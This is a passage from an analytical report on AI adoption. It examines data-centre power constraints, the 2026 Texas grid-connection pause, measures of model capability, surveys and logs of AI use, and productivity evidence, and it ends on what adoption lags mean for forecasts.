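Like the energy samples, these data sets contain only technologies that succeeded. Comin and Mestieri chose 25 major technologies from a collection of 104, selecting ones with good data for both rich and poor countries. They assume that these are representative of everything invented in the period, but a technology that failed, or that never spread beyond a few rich countries, had little chance of being included.

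The samples also contain no technology that could do most of the work of its own adoption. Some technologies have done part of it, as when railways carried rails to the end of the line or engineers used computers to design new ones. But people had to draw up new factory layouts for electric motors and train the workers. If advanced AI could do much of that work, the historical averages might overestimate how long its adoption would take. It would still face other delays, such as old equipment that is cheap to keep running and buildings that take years to construct.

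## Building power supply for data centres

AI software can reach millions of users within days, but it runs on chips in data centres, which use a lot of electricity and take months or years to build. The IEA estimates that data centres of all kinds used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 and 485 in 2025, an increase of 17%. The 2025 figure is about 1.5% of the world's electricity, or an average of 55 gigawatts.

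Power demand from AI is growing much faster than total data centre demand. AI data centres could draw about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, and the record power capacity for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. A new power plant in the United States now takes about five years to go from applying for a grid connection to operating. If the record kept doubling every ten months, it would double six times in those five years.

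It is uncertain how much power data centres will need. A government-backed report put American data centres' use at 176 terawatt-hours in 2023 and projected 325 to 580 by 2028, according to eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid*. That implies growth of 13% to 27% a year.

### The largest sites

These are the three largest sites in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), along with the largest planned one:

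| Site | Computing power capacity, November 2026 (megawatts) | Planned capacity (megawatts) | Planned completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 | 1,925 | 2028 |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI, formerly xAI) | 946 | 1,531 | 2027 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 | – | – |
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | – | 2,263 | 2028 |

The figures exclude cooling, which typically adds 20–40% at peak. Epoch estimates many of them from cooling equipment visible in satellite images, and expects about four in five to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. New Carlisle's lead over Colossus 2 is therefore too small to be certain.

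Investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, double its earlier share, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch also projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. OpenAI's Stargate project has a planned budget of $500 billion and should exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029.

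### From an empty site to full power

A company that wants to build a large data centre first needs land and permits. It also asks the grid operator for a connection, and the operator studies whether existing lines can carry the load and what upgrades they need. The site then needs a substation, where large transformers lower the grid's voltage. Some sites also need new transmission lines and power plants. These steps overlap, so adding up the times below would overstate the total.

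| Step | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Land and permits | varies too much by place for a typical figure |
| Data centre, from empty land to first operation | under two years |
| Grid study and agreement, for a power plant | over three years |
| Delivery of large transformers for a substation | two to four years |
| Delivery of a large gas turbine | up to about seven years |
| New gas generation | two to five years |
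| Solar farm in California, from grid agreement to operation | over four years |
| New nuclear plants and transmission lines | five to ten years |

The equipment waits come from Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid*. The ranges for gas, nuclear and transmission are rough planning horizons from National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI*. The gas range doesn't fit well with a seven-year wait for turbines. New gas plants can probably open within five years only if their owners ordered turbines early or use smaller turbines and engines.

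The data-centre figure is also less certain than it looks. In its work on construction speed, Epoch AI dates the start of building from satellite images or permits, but it can't see when the chips are switched on. It assumes that operation begins 150 days after the roof is finished, unless the power or cooling equipment is still missing. A data centre can also start operating long before it reaches full power.

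### What the grid queues record

The best public record of grid connections is an annual survey by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. It covers power plants and storage, not data centres, so it shows how quickly new supply arrives but gives only a rough indication of how long data centres wait to connect.

*Queued Up* (Rand, Manderlink and colleagues, 2025) found that the typical plant completed in 2024 had taken 55 months from its connection request to commercial operation, up from 36 months in 2015 and 22 in 2008. The next edition puts the time at more than five years, according to the American Public Power Association.

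Getting a grid agreement is only part of the wait. The time from signing the agreement to starting operation rose from 19 months for plants built in 2015 to 35 months for those built in 2024, which accounts for most of the increase in the total wait. These figures are approximate because the laboratory had both dates for only 1,161 of its 4,432 completed projects. In California, the delays after signing came largely from finding buyers for the power, getting permits and waiting for transmission lines, which faster grid studies would have done little to speed up.

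These figures reflect past conditions. A plant completed in 2024 after 55 months applied in about 2020, under older rules and with fewer competing requests. Recent reforms may have made the process faster, but completed plants won't show the effect for years. The total capacity waiting has already fallen, from nearly 2,600 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 2,061 at the end of 2025.

The averages also exclude projects that are still waiting or were withdrawn. Completion dates are missing for about a quarter of the finished plants, and withdrawal dates for about half of the cancelled ones. The records don't include developers' reasons for withdrawing, which may include a huge bill for grid upgrades or never having had the money to build.

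### Why manufacturers don't simply build more factories

Kaufman (2025) reported that GE Vernova, the leading American maker of gas turbines, already had an order backlog of about ten years in early 2025. That seems to give the company a strong reason to expand.

But it could leave factories idle, a risk Kramer and Haigh described for earlier energy sources. Suppose a manufacturer makes ten turbines a year and has orders for 70. Doubling its capacity would cut the wait from seven years to three and a half, but after that the manufacturer would need 20 new orders every year to keep the larger factory busy.

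The AI boom is a risky basis for such a bet because it depends on a few customers with uncertain futures. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* estimated that in 2025 capital spending on behalf of OpenAI and Anthropic was about five times their revenue. Their revenue has grown quickly since then, but a turbine maker also has to worry about orders in the 2030s, and it loses very little when customers have to wait.

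### How the fastest builders avoid the wait

xAI reportedly built its first Colossus site, in Memphis, in 122 days, after hearing that it would take two years. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives both figures. The site started at 140 megawatts, much smaller than today's largest, and xAI powered it with gas turbines next to the data centre instead of waiting for a full grid connection.

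Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, writes that xAI's turbines reportedly lacked pollution controls. An analysis by University of Tennessee researchers found that nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, spiked in nearby neighbourhoods after the turbines were installed. xAI may also have installed turbines before it had permits for them. It therefore moved quickly partly by bypassing the grid, and possibly also by taking steps that a more cautious company would have delayed.

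OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, uses a less extreme version of this approach, starting with on-site gas turbines and connecting to the grid later. Epoch estimated its construction time at around two years and its cost at $32 billion, most of it for computing equipment.

That cost explains why companies will pay so much to avoid a delay. Suppose a $32 billion site loses its value evenly over five years, or $6.4 billion a year. If it draws a gigawatt around the clock and power costs $60 per megawatt-hour, its yearly power bill is about $530 million. Paying double for power would cost an extra $2.6 billion over five years. Leaving the finished site idle for six months would waste $3.2 billion. (The price and the lifetime are assumptions, and a company that could delay its chip deliveries would lose less.)

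Data centres that generate their own power still have to wait for turbines, and 404 Media points out that power plants take years to build, unlike the data centres they supply. Backup diesel generators can't fill the gap for long. Under the US Clean Air Act, a site that emits more than 100 tons of pollutants a year faces much stricter permitting, and about a gigawatt of generators could reach that limit within hours.

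Data centres could avoid much of the construction by using less power when demand peaks. Grid operators plan for the few hours a year when demand is highest, so lines and power plants have spare capacity most of the time. Ostrovsky reports that American grids could supply another 76 gigawatts if data centres cut their yearly consumption by 0.25%, all of it at peak times. That cut is equivalent to switching off for 22 hours a year. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a similar estimate from Duke University, that grids could supply roughly 100 more gigawatts without new power plants or grid upgrades.

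For the $32 billion site, losing 22 hours of computing a year would waste about $16 million. That is tiny compared with the cost of a delay, but not every data centre has agreed to such interruptions. Ostrovsky notes that significant technical problems remain, and long training runs need steady power. The estimates also cover the whole country, whereas a developer needs spare capacity on particular lines. Batteries could keep the chips running through a short peak, but they typically run out after a few hours, so they wouldn't help much in a week of extreme cold.

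### The Texas pause

Texas has been one of the easier places to connect new power plants. ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, lets them connect without waiting for wider grid upgrades and cuts their output when lines are full. Plants that reached construction there in 2025 had spent an average of 2.9 years in the queue, the shortest of any region, according to Enverus' *2026 ISO Dynamics and Market Trends*.

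By July 2026 large electricity users had asked ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, for 474 gigawatts, about 90% of it for data centres. The grid's record peak demand, set that month, was 91 gigawatts. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to connect to the grid. POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026) reports that he blamed some data centres for ignoring an earlier state survey of their water and power use.

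The same day, ERCOT suspended Batch Zero, its first group study of large users, and stopped approving data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more to switch on. Sites that generate all their own power seemed to be exempt, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). But on 21 September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres, which probably held up some on-site gas plants.

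The agency resumed issuing permits by 16 November, but National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had ended the grid pause. It described news reports that Texas had lifted its freeze as only partly correct.

The audit began in September (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*). By early December, 95% of projects had answered the survey of more than 250 questions, but only six were open to publishing their answers (KEDT, 2026, *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage*). ERCOT planned to finish by 10 December, and regulators were to discuss the findings a week later. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised a moratorium on data centres, so even that discussion may not settle the matter.

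The pause had lasted about four months by then. That is short compared with the time needed to build a transmission line, but the pause came without warning and had no fixed end. Officials said it could also affect grid planning, including ERCOT's long-term demand forecast and reliability assessment, according to Walton (2026) in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*. New York had also begun a year-long halt in July, according to IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections*.

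### Why a queue overstates what people will build

Thomas Gleeson, Texas's chief utility regulator, does not expect the state to connect all 474 gigawatts of new demand. He said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here".

Holding a place in the queue is cheap compared with building a data centre. Most large users had to put up $50,000 per megawatt to enter Batch Zero, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). For a one-gigawatt site, that is $50 million, or less than 0.2% of what Abilene costs. A developer who wants one site can therefore afford to apply for several and build wherever the connection comes first. If every developer applied in five places, the queue would be five times the real demand.

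A Texas law passed in 2025 is meant to reduce duplicate requests for grid connections. Before ERCOT will study a project, large users must disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state, show that they control the site and make financial commitments. The disclosure rule doesn't cover requests in other states, though.

In September ERCOT provisionally sorted its large projects into three groups:

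| ERCOT's classification | Projects | Gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Top tier ("base load") | 204 | 66.4 |
| Second tier ("studied load") | 158 | 127.9 |
| Excluded from Batch Zero | 373 | 302.2 |

Only 13% of the capacity in the Texas queue made the top tier. The excluded projects averaged 810 megawatts, compared with 325 for those in the top tier, so a few enormous proposals can inflate the queue's total capacity. Most of the queue will probably never be built, but the top tier alone equals nearly three-quarters of the state's record peak demand, and Texas would need a huge expansion of its grid to serve it.

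Power-plant queues are just as inflated. Of the capacity that developers requested between 2000 and 2019, 13% was operating by the end of 2024 and 77% had been withdrawn. The completion rate was 17% for gas, 9% for solar and 5% for batteries. Projects with a signed agreement are more likely to be built, but only about half of the agreements signed between 2000 and 2021 had led to an operating plant.

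Phantom data centres can make a power shortage look worse than it is, while phantom power plants can make relief look closer. A forecaster who compares the two queues is relying on totals that are both inflated by unknown amounts.

### Will power slow AI computing before 2030?

CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* describes "a severe near-term supply crunch". Hyperdimensional's *Out of Thin Air* says shortages of transmission lines, transformers and turbines probably won't fully end within the next few years. Epoch AI has published a broader argument that AI computing will grow more slowly as further scaling requires new data centres and chip factories, because building them takes longer than renting existing chips did.

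Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) argues that America has enough electricity and that the problem is getting it to data centres. But supply doesn't seem to be sufficient everywhere. PJM, the country's largest grid, failed to buy enough future generating capacity in 2025 to meet its projected demand, according to Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*.

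The opposing argument is that power makes up too little of a data centre's cost to stop companies from building. In the Abilene-sized example above, power is about 8% of the yearly cost, so doubling its price would raise the total by about 8%. Companies willing to buy the chips should be willing to pay that. Ostrovsky thinks the United States will "probably" supply the power, and Epoch argued in a December 2025 article that power is less of a bottleneck than people think.

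The largest sites support this view so far. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found slower growth in the performance of leading systems, which doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025. But record-breaking sites belong to the companies that were best at finding power, so they are weak evidence about projects that are still waiting for it.

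A company can get a turbine sooner by paying more. But if manufacturers can make only so many turbines and transformers a year, higher bids won't increase the industry's total supply until somebody builds another factory. The cost argument is therefore strongest for the next year or two and for the richest companies, and it weakens as the industry's total demand grows.

That total can't keep doubling every year for long. At that rate, 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025 would become 960 by the end of 2030, nearly three-quarters of the current combined capacity of all American power plants. Even Ostrovsky's optimistic projection that American AI data centres could need 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade implies slower growth. If half of the 30 gigawatts was in the United States, reaching 100 by the end of 2030 would take growth of about 46% a year.

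Slower growth in power wouldn't slow the growth of computing capacity by the same amount, because chips keep getting more efficient. If a site's computing capacity doubles every seven months while its power doubles every ten, computing per watt improves by about 43% a year, close to the 40% that Rahman found for leading chips. Companies that couldn't get more power could still gain computing capacity by replacing old chips with new ones.

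The cost argument also omits the effect on other electricity buyers. Wholesale prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states rose 76% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, and an independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centres. Others blame the grid operator's flawed forecasts. Households can absorb such an increase less easily than AI companies can, and their opposition as voters could restrict data centres even where the owners are willing to pay for the power.

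Limited power supply will probably slow the growth of AI computing somewhat before 2030, mainly by delaying particular sites and pushing companies towards expensive on-site gas, but it seems unlikely to stop that growth. A sharper slowdown is more likely if there are a few more pauses like the one in Texas or if the wait for turbines is still around seven years in 2028, and less likely if agreements to cut demand at peak times become widespread.

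## AI since 2023: what models can do against how people and firms use them

How much work AI does depends on the computing power data centres supply, what the models can do and how much people use them. Capability and use have both grown quickly since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. They are hard to compare because researchers measure them in different units, and because estimates of adoption range from under 10% to almost 90%.

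### Two measures of what models can do

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, times skilled people on tasks and gives models the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long those people take, at which the model has a 50% chance of success. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. The horizon grew 61-fold in the 29 months between their releases, doubling about every five months. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026.

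A 12-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need for a task, and a model may finish it much faster. METR's tasks are mostly programming problems with a clear test of success, which much office work lacks. A 50% chance of success is also too low for many jobs, and METR's horizons for 80% success are several times shorter. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%, and the GPT-5 figure above predates that correction. METR also has too few long tasks to test the newest models properly. It regards estimates above 16 hours as unreliable, so in spring 2026 it reported Claude Mythos Preview's horizon only as "at least 16 hours".

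Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) covers a wider range of skills. It combines scores from many benchmarks by estimating each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability, so models tested on different benchmarks can be placed on one scale. The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 to 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The units are arbitrary, like degrees Celsius, so a score of 150 doesn't mean 19% more ability than 126. Any flaws in the benchmarks also affect the index, and a model that scores well may still be awkward to use at work.

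### Capability and use on the same dates

The table sets both measures beside two American surveys of AI use.

| | METR time horizon | Best ECI score | Firms using AI (Census Bureau) | Employees using AI at work (Gallup) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3.5 minutes (March) | 126 (March) | – | 21% |
| February 2024 | – | – | 5% | – |
| August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 150 | – | – |
| Late 2025 | 5.3 hours | – | 18% | – |
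| February to May 2026 | 12 hours, then at least 16 | – | – | 52% (May) |
| July to September 2026 | – | 167 | 22% (July) | – |

The Census Bureau asks firms whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. In late 2025 it widened the question from using AI to produce goods or services to using it in any business function, so the jump from 5% to 18% exaggerates the growth. The share of firms using AI then rose from 18% to 22% in eight months with the question unchanged, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). Gallup's figures, which the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reports, include anyone who uses AI in their job at least a few times a year.

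A third source is *Firm Data on AI*, a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), based on a survey of senior executives. The share of British firms in the survey that use AI rose from 61% in early 2025 to 71% in January 2026, according to klementoninvesting's *High hopes*.

The three surveys give very different levels of adoption but roughly similar speeds. If adoption follows a logistic curve, the Census figures imply a takeover time of about 12 years, Gallup's about nine, and the British ones about eight. Rounding alone could put the Census estimate anywhere from 10 to 15 years. The median in Fisher and Pry's list of substitutions was 26 years. By the loosest definition of adoption, then, AI is spreading two to three times as fast as those technologies did.

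### Why the shares differ so much

Yotzov and colleagues note that recent estimates of AI adoption differ more than tenfold, and suggest that survey timing, question wording, the mix of firms and the choice of respondents all contribute. Estimates differ widely even within one country.

In a World Bank survey, 42.7% of American firms used some form of AI (Orrell, 2026, *THE DAILY SCRAPE*). The latest figure from Ramp, a payments company, is 55.9%, based on what its business customers buy rather than on survey answers (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). In the executive survey, the American share was 78% (Business Standard, *AI's productivity promise remains elusive for 90% executives, study finds*).

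| Source | Date | Share of US firms | What counts as adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | July 2026 | 22% | Used AI in the past two weeks |
| World Bank | 2025–26 | 42.7% | Uses some form of AI |
| Ramp | September 2026 | 55.9% | Paid for an AI product that month |
| Yotzov and colleagues | November 2025 | 78% | An executive reports that the firm uses AI |

Ramp's method misses free tools and counts unused subscriptions. Its customers may also be keener on new software than the average firm, since they chose a modern payments service. Executives know about projects that a bookkeeper filling in a government form might not, but they may also count a pilot scheme that few people have noticed.

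The highest figures come from the consulting firm McKinsey. In its 2026 survey, 89% of respondents worked for organisations that used AI in at least one business function. Benaich points out that the survey covered 1,719 people in 97 countries and that 36% of them work for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, though very few firms are that large.

Large firms are much more likely than small ones to use AI, and the gap is growing. In 2025, 20% of firms with at least ten employees used AI, compared with 52% of those with at least 250, according to the South African news site IT-Online's report on the OECD's *Digital Economy and Society Outlook 2026*. The OECD's December 2026 *Economic Outlook*, as reported by the Nigerian business site Nairametrics, found that the gap in AI use between large firms and those with fewer than 50 employees widened from 23 percentage points in 2023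 to 35 in 2025. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) found a similar pattern for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Among respondents from large organisations, the share deploying agents at scale rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while among those from smaller ones it stayed at 22%.

Because of this difference, the share of firms that use AI can be far from the share of workers employed at those firms. Suppose an economy has 99 firms with ten employees each and one with 1,000, and only the largest firm uses AI. The adoption rate is 1% by firm and about 50% by employment. In the Census survey of February 2024, the two rates were 5% and 9%. Even the employment-weighted rate doesn't measure how many people use AI, since it counts everyone at an adopting firm, including those who don't use it.

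The executive survey needs care because it exists in several versions. The March 2026 version covers nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and puts average adoption at 69%. The October revision covers close to 9,000 in seven countries, according to 24 Chasa, and puts it at 78%, the same as the earlier figure for the United States alone. Some of the rise may come from the added countries. Still, the executives in the March version expected only 75% of firms to be using AI within three years, so they may have underestimated how fast it would spread.

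AI adoption also differs less between countries than the history of older technologies would suggest. According to World Bank figures reported by Nairametrics, adoption among formal Nigerian businesses rose from under 5% in 2022 to about 40% in 2025, level with the United States. In India the share was 23.4%, and Orrell notes that India was further behind in advanced uses than in overall use. Comin and Mestieri found a similar pattern, in which newer technologies reach poorer countries quickly but people there use them less intensively. Many businesses in rich countries are not adopting AI either. *Half of Canadian businesses aren't buying the AI story* (Friesen, 2026) reports that 52.7% of Canadian businesses had no plans to use it.

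### How often people use it

The lowest figures count only daily use for work. The OECD's December report, quoted in Common Dreams' *‘A Pretty Doom and Gloom Scenario’*, found that 60–75% of adults in most OECD and G20 countries use generative AI at least occasionally, but that "less than 10% of individuals" use it daily for work. The figures come from a survey of nearly 70,000 adults in 62 countries that the OECD developed with Google and the polling company Ipsos. The OECD's November report put generative AI use among individuals at only 37%, but that was for 2025, and the two reports probably drew on different surveys.

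Daily use looks more common in surveys of workers. In August 2026, 18% of employed people in a European Central Bank survey used AI at work every day and 44% used it at least weekly, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Eurozone workers see AI gains but fear job losses*. Much of the apparent conflict with the OECD comes from measuring use among workers rather than all adults. If 60% of adults have jobs, 18% of workers is about 11% of adults.

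Hours measure intensity of use better than days. The executives in the NBER survey used AI an average of 1.5 hours a week, about 4% of a 40-hour week, and only 7% used it for more than five hours. Their employees may use it more.

The most detailed data on AI use at work come from Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*. They asked a nationally representative sample of American workers for their exact occupation, then showed each person the ten most important tasks in that occupation according to a government database. The workers ticked the tasks they regularly did, then those for which they used generative AI. The adoption rate for each task is the share of people doing it who use AI for it.

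Bick and colleagues describe workers' use of AI as "widespread but shallow". Workers used AI for many tasks, but for most tasks, fewer than half of the people who did them used it. Adoption was highest in management, finance and computing, and lowest in manual and personal-service work.

"Exposure scores", which other researchers had built to predict where AI could be useful, explained between 7% and 44% of the variation in these rates across tasks, depending on the score. Clerical workers used AI less than the scores predicted, perhaps because of privacy rules or limited technical skills, while people with a lot of freedom in their jobs used it more.

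### What usage logs add

Logs can show growth that a yes-or-no survey misses. Chatterji and colleagues counted the output tokens, or fragments of text, that OpenAI's models produced for organisations on ChatGPT Enterprise. The total grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. It grew about fourfold at organisations that had joined by June 2025, doubling every four and a half months. About half of the overall growth therefore came from existing customers, whom a survey would have recorded as adopters at both dates.

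Some of this growth may not come from extra use. If a new model writes longer answers, token counts rise even if people ask no more questions. In early 2026, usage accelerated among all customers at once, whenever they had joined, so the cause was probably a change in the product or the models and not just customers gaining experience. But a better model could also have given people more reason to use it.

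Executives also appear to be a poor guide to how much their staff use AI. In the logs, early-career workers sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average active user at the same firm, and executives sent fewer than that average. Use per employee was lower at bigger companies.

Each company's logs cover only its own customers and often omit their occupations. Bick and colleagues found that the missing occupations distort published lists of what people use chatbots for. Software sorted more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations into the task "Edit written materials or documents", although only 2.4% of workers have an occupation that includes it. A lawyer revising a contract was presumably editing too, but the chat should have been classified as legal work. Task rankings from Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Microsoft's logs and from the survey agreed only weakly, with every correlation below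 0.4.

### Evidence that uptake is unusually fast

Surveys that find shallow use of AI can obscure how little time people have had to adopt it. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (Schubert, 2026) describes the spread of generative AI as one of the fastest waves of technology adoption in history. It cites *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024), which found that 39% of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using the technology by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release. Adoption was faster than it had been for the personal computer or the internet.

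Most of AI's lead over the computer in speed of adoption came from use outside work. That speed is less surprising given that ChatGPT was a free app and a computer cost thousands of dollars. ChatGPT reportedly now has more than a billion weekly users, or about one in eight people worldwide.

Revenue is another useful measure, since customers who use AI more generally pay more. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News. By August 2026 it was above $40 billion, according to The Business Times, and Anthropic's was above $65 billion, according to a source cited by Reuters. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve Board economists, finds that companies that make AI models already account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output.

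Revenue doesn't measure how widely AI use has spread, because a few heavy users may account for much of the revenue, and falling prices can hide growth in use. The two companies' combined revenue of $105 billion is also still less than 0.1% of world output.

Some survey figures on spending are hard to reconcile with that total. Orrell reports that a subset of American firms in the revised NBER survey expected to spend about $2,000 per employee on AI in 2026. If every American employer spent that much, the total would be over $300 billion, about three times the two companies' worldwide revenue. Either those firms are unusual or their figures include a lot of other spending, such as on hardware, consultants and their own staff.

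Software development is the clearest case of fast and deep adoption. In a 2025 survey by Google's DORA research group, 90% of software professionals used AI at work, for a median of two hours a day. Executives in the NBER survey used it for less time than that in a whole week. Tinkoff and colleagues report that 31% of large organisations are deploying coding agents at scale. In the same study, 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying a software product or feature because they could build it themselves.

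### More code, but not as many more products

Programmers adopted AI so thoroughly that their output is a good test of what happens after adoption. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only about 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

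We would expect this pattern if AI sped up only one part of the job. Suppose that writing code is 36% of the work behind a release and that AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before. The total work per release then falls by 23%, so the same team can produce 30% more releases. We chose the 36% to fit the two findings rather than measuring it. Another explanation is that some of the extra code is of little value, and the flat downloads give this some support. But downloads also depend on how much software people want, which faster programming doesn't change.

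Brian Elliott, a workplace consultant quoted in *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026), gives a similar explanation. He says AI has made code faster to write but hasn't sped up decisions about what to do with it.

### Effects on productivity so far

Most executives have seen little effect from AI on their firms. In the March version of the NBER survey, 89% reported no change in labour productivity from AI over the previous three years, and more than 90% reported no change in employment. The average productivity gain was about 0.29% over those three years, according to Business Standard. The October revision raises the estimate to 0.2 percentage points a year, or about 0.6% over three years, and the executives expect 0.6 points a year over the next three.

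National statistics don't show a clear effect either. Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis in June 2026, conclude that AI's effect on American productivity has been small so far. Productivity growth has picked up, but mostly for reasons that predate generative AI.

Workers give a more favourable account. In the European Central Bank's June survey, 56% of those who used AI at work said they got more done, and 47% reported better quality. Those who said they got no more done most often blamed the time needed to check and correct the results.

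In a government survey of nearly 10,000 New Zealand businesses, 52% used AI, and almost 60% of those said it had made workers more productive, according to Xinhua's *New Zealand businesses report productivity gains from AI* (2026). That is about 31% of all firms, compared with at most 11% in the NBER survey. The difference may be partly because the New Zealand survey was more recent, and partly because Yotzov and colleagues defined productivity as sales per employee, which may not change when staff finish a report sooner.

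Two other studies found positive effects. For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed nearly 750 executives, who reported gains and expected larger ones in 2026. This is compatible with the NBER survey, where the average is also above zero. In *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, Colajanni (2026) found that labour productivity in Europe was higher where more firms used AI, especially for image recognition and process automation. Colajanni wrote the paper for Eurochambres, an association of chambers of commerce that wants firms to adopt AI. The correlation also doesn't show whether AI use or higher productivity came first, since Yotzov and colleagues found that productive firms are more likely to adopt AI.

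The gains that individuals report are mostly not showing up in company accounts. In McKinsey's survey, 80% of respondents said that AI had raised their own productivity, but only 37% saw any effect on their organisation's operating profit, according to Dünya's *Yapay zekâda büyük çelişki, şirketlerin yalnız yüzde 6'sı güçlü sonuç alıyor*. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, found that profit margins and revenue per worker had stayed flat at S&P 500 companies outside the seven largest technology firms. But flat margins are weak evidence that AI has no value, because if competitors all cut their costs and then their prices, customers get the benefit and margins stay the same.

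One likely reason for the small effects is that firms have added AI to their existing ways of working, as factory owners once did with electric motors. About three-quarters of the organisations with the best results in McKinsey's survey had fundamentally redesigned how they work, compared with about a quarter of the others. Business Today's *AI budgets are rising, but costs are becoming a bigger problem* reports that only 20% of departments in a survey by Wharton and GBK Collective had fully transformed their workflows. Redesign may improve results, but successful companies may also find it easier to pay for.

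Schubert has better evidence that earlier investments matter, at least for adoption. He compared American firms that faced different levels of pressure from rival employers in their labour markets to offer remote work during the pandemic. A ten-percentage-point increase in the share of remote jobs in a firm's hiring raised the share of its later job adverts that mentioned generative AI by 0.4 percentage points. Remote work had pushed firms to buy data systems and hire technical staff, and both were useful again when generative AI arrived. However, the effect is modest, and job adverts capture official policy better than everyday use.

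Some firms are also holding back on purpose. Peck reports that banks have put off major changes because of security worries and possible liability if an AI agent misused a customer's account. In its filing to go public, Anthropic lists "natural resistance to change within organizations" as an obstacle to its growth.

### Why the gap has no single size

Comparing the growth of capability and adoption is an unreliable way to measure an adoption gap, because the result depends on the measures chosen. The time horizon grew about 200-fold between March 2023 and February 2026, while the Census measure of adoption grew about fourfold between early 2024 and mid-2026, partly because the survey question was broadened. These figures suggest that capability grew faster. But the ECI rose by only a third between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra, which would suggest that adoption grew faster.

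A share of firms also can't grow 200-fold from 5%, because it stops at 100%, while minutes and index points have no such limit. Plotting all three on one chart doesn't make them comparable, since the distance between the lines depends on the scales chosen for the axes.

Adoption rates also don't measure changes in what people use AI for. A firm that drafted emails with GPT-4 in 2023 and now has agents writing its software counts as one adopter both times. Yes-or-no questions therefore create part of the apparent gap, and the growth in tokens and revenue suggests they create much of it.

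A gap between what models can do and how people use them is meaningful when both are measured in the same unit. The best example is Bick and colleagues' finding that, for most tasks, fewer than half of the people who do them use AI. Most of the others could get the same models, so a lack of capability can't be the main reason they don't use AI, unless tasks with the same name differ a lot between jobs. Skills, employers' rules and personal choice probably explain more of the gap.

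A fuller measure would list the tasks that AI can do reliably and for less than a person costs, and count how many of them people give it. The exposure scores are the closest we have to such a list, but researchers published them between 2018 and 2024, before models could do hours of work on their own. An up-to-date list would probably be longer and show more unused capability.

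## What adoption lags imply for forecasts of AI-driven change

If models can already do more work than people give them, forecasts of AI's effects depend on how long that capability stays unused. Some researchers expect adoption to take decades, as it did with electricity. Others expect AI to become good enough to bring about its own adoption.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) separates this question from how soon artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI here means AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Someone can expect AGI by 2030 and no major effect on jobs until 2045 without contradiction. The review, written for the research organisation RAND, mostly collects other people's arguments. Language models drafted most of its text, which the researchers then checked and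 revised.

A survey of AI researchers cited in the review gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. The 69-year difference is a poor measure of the lag between capability and adoption, because it mostly reflects how the researchers responded to different wording. The review says at one point that the later date requires deployment as well as capability, but the survey asked when machines could do every occupation, not when employers would use them.

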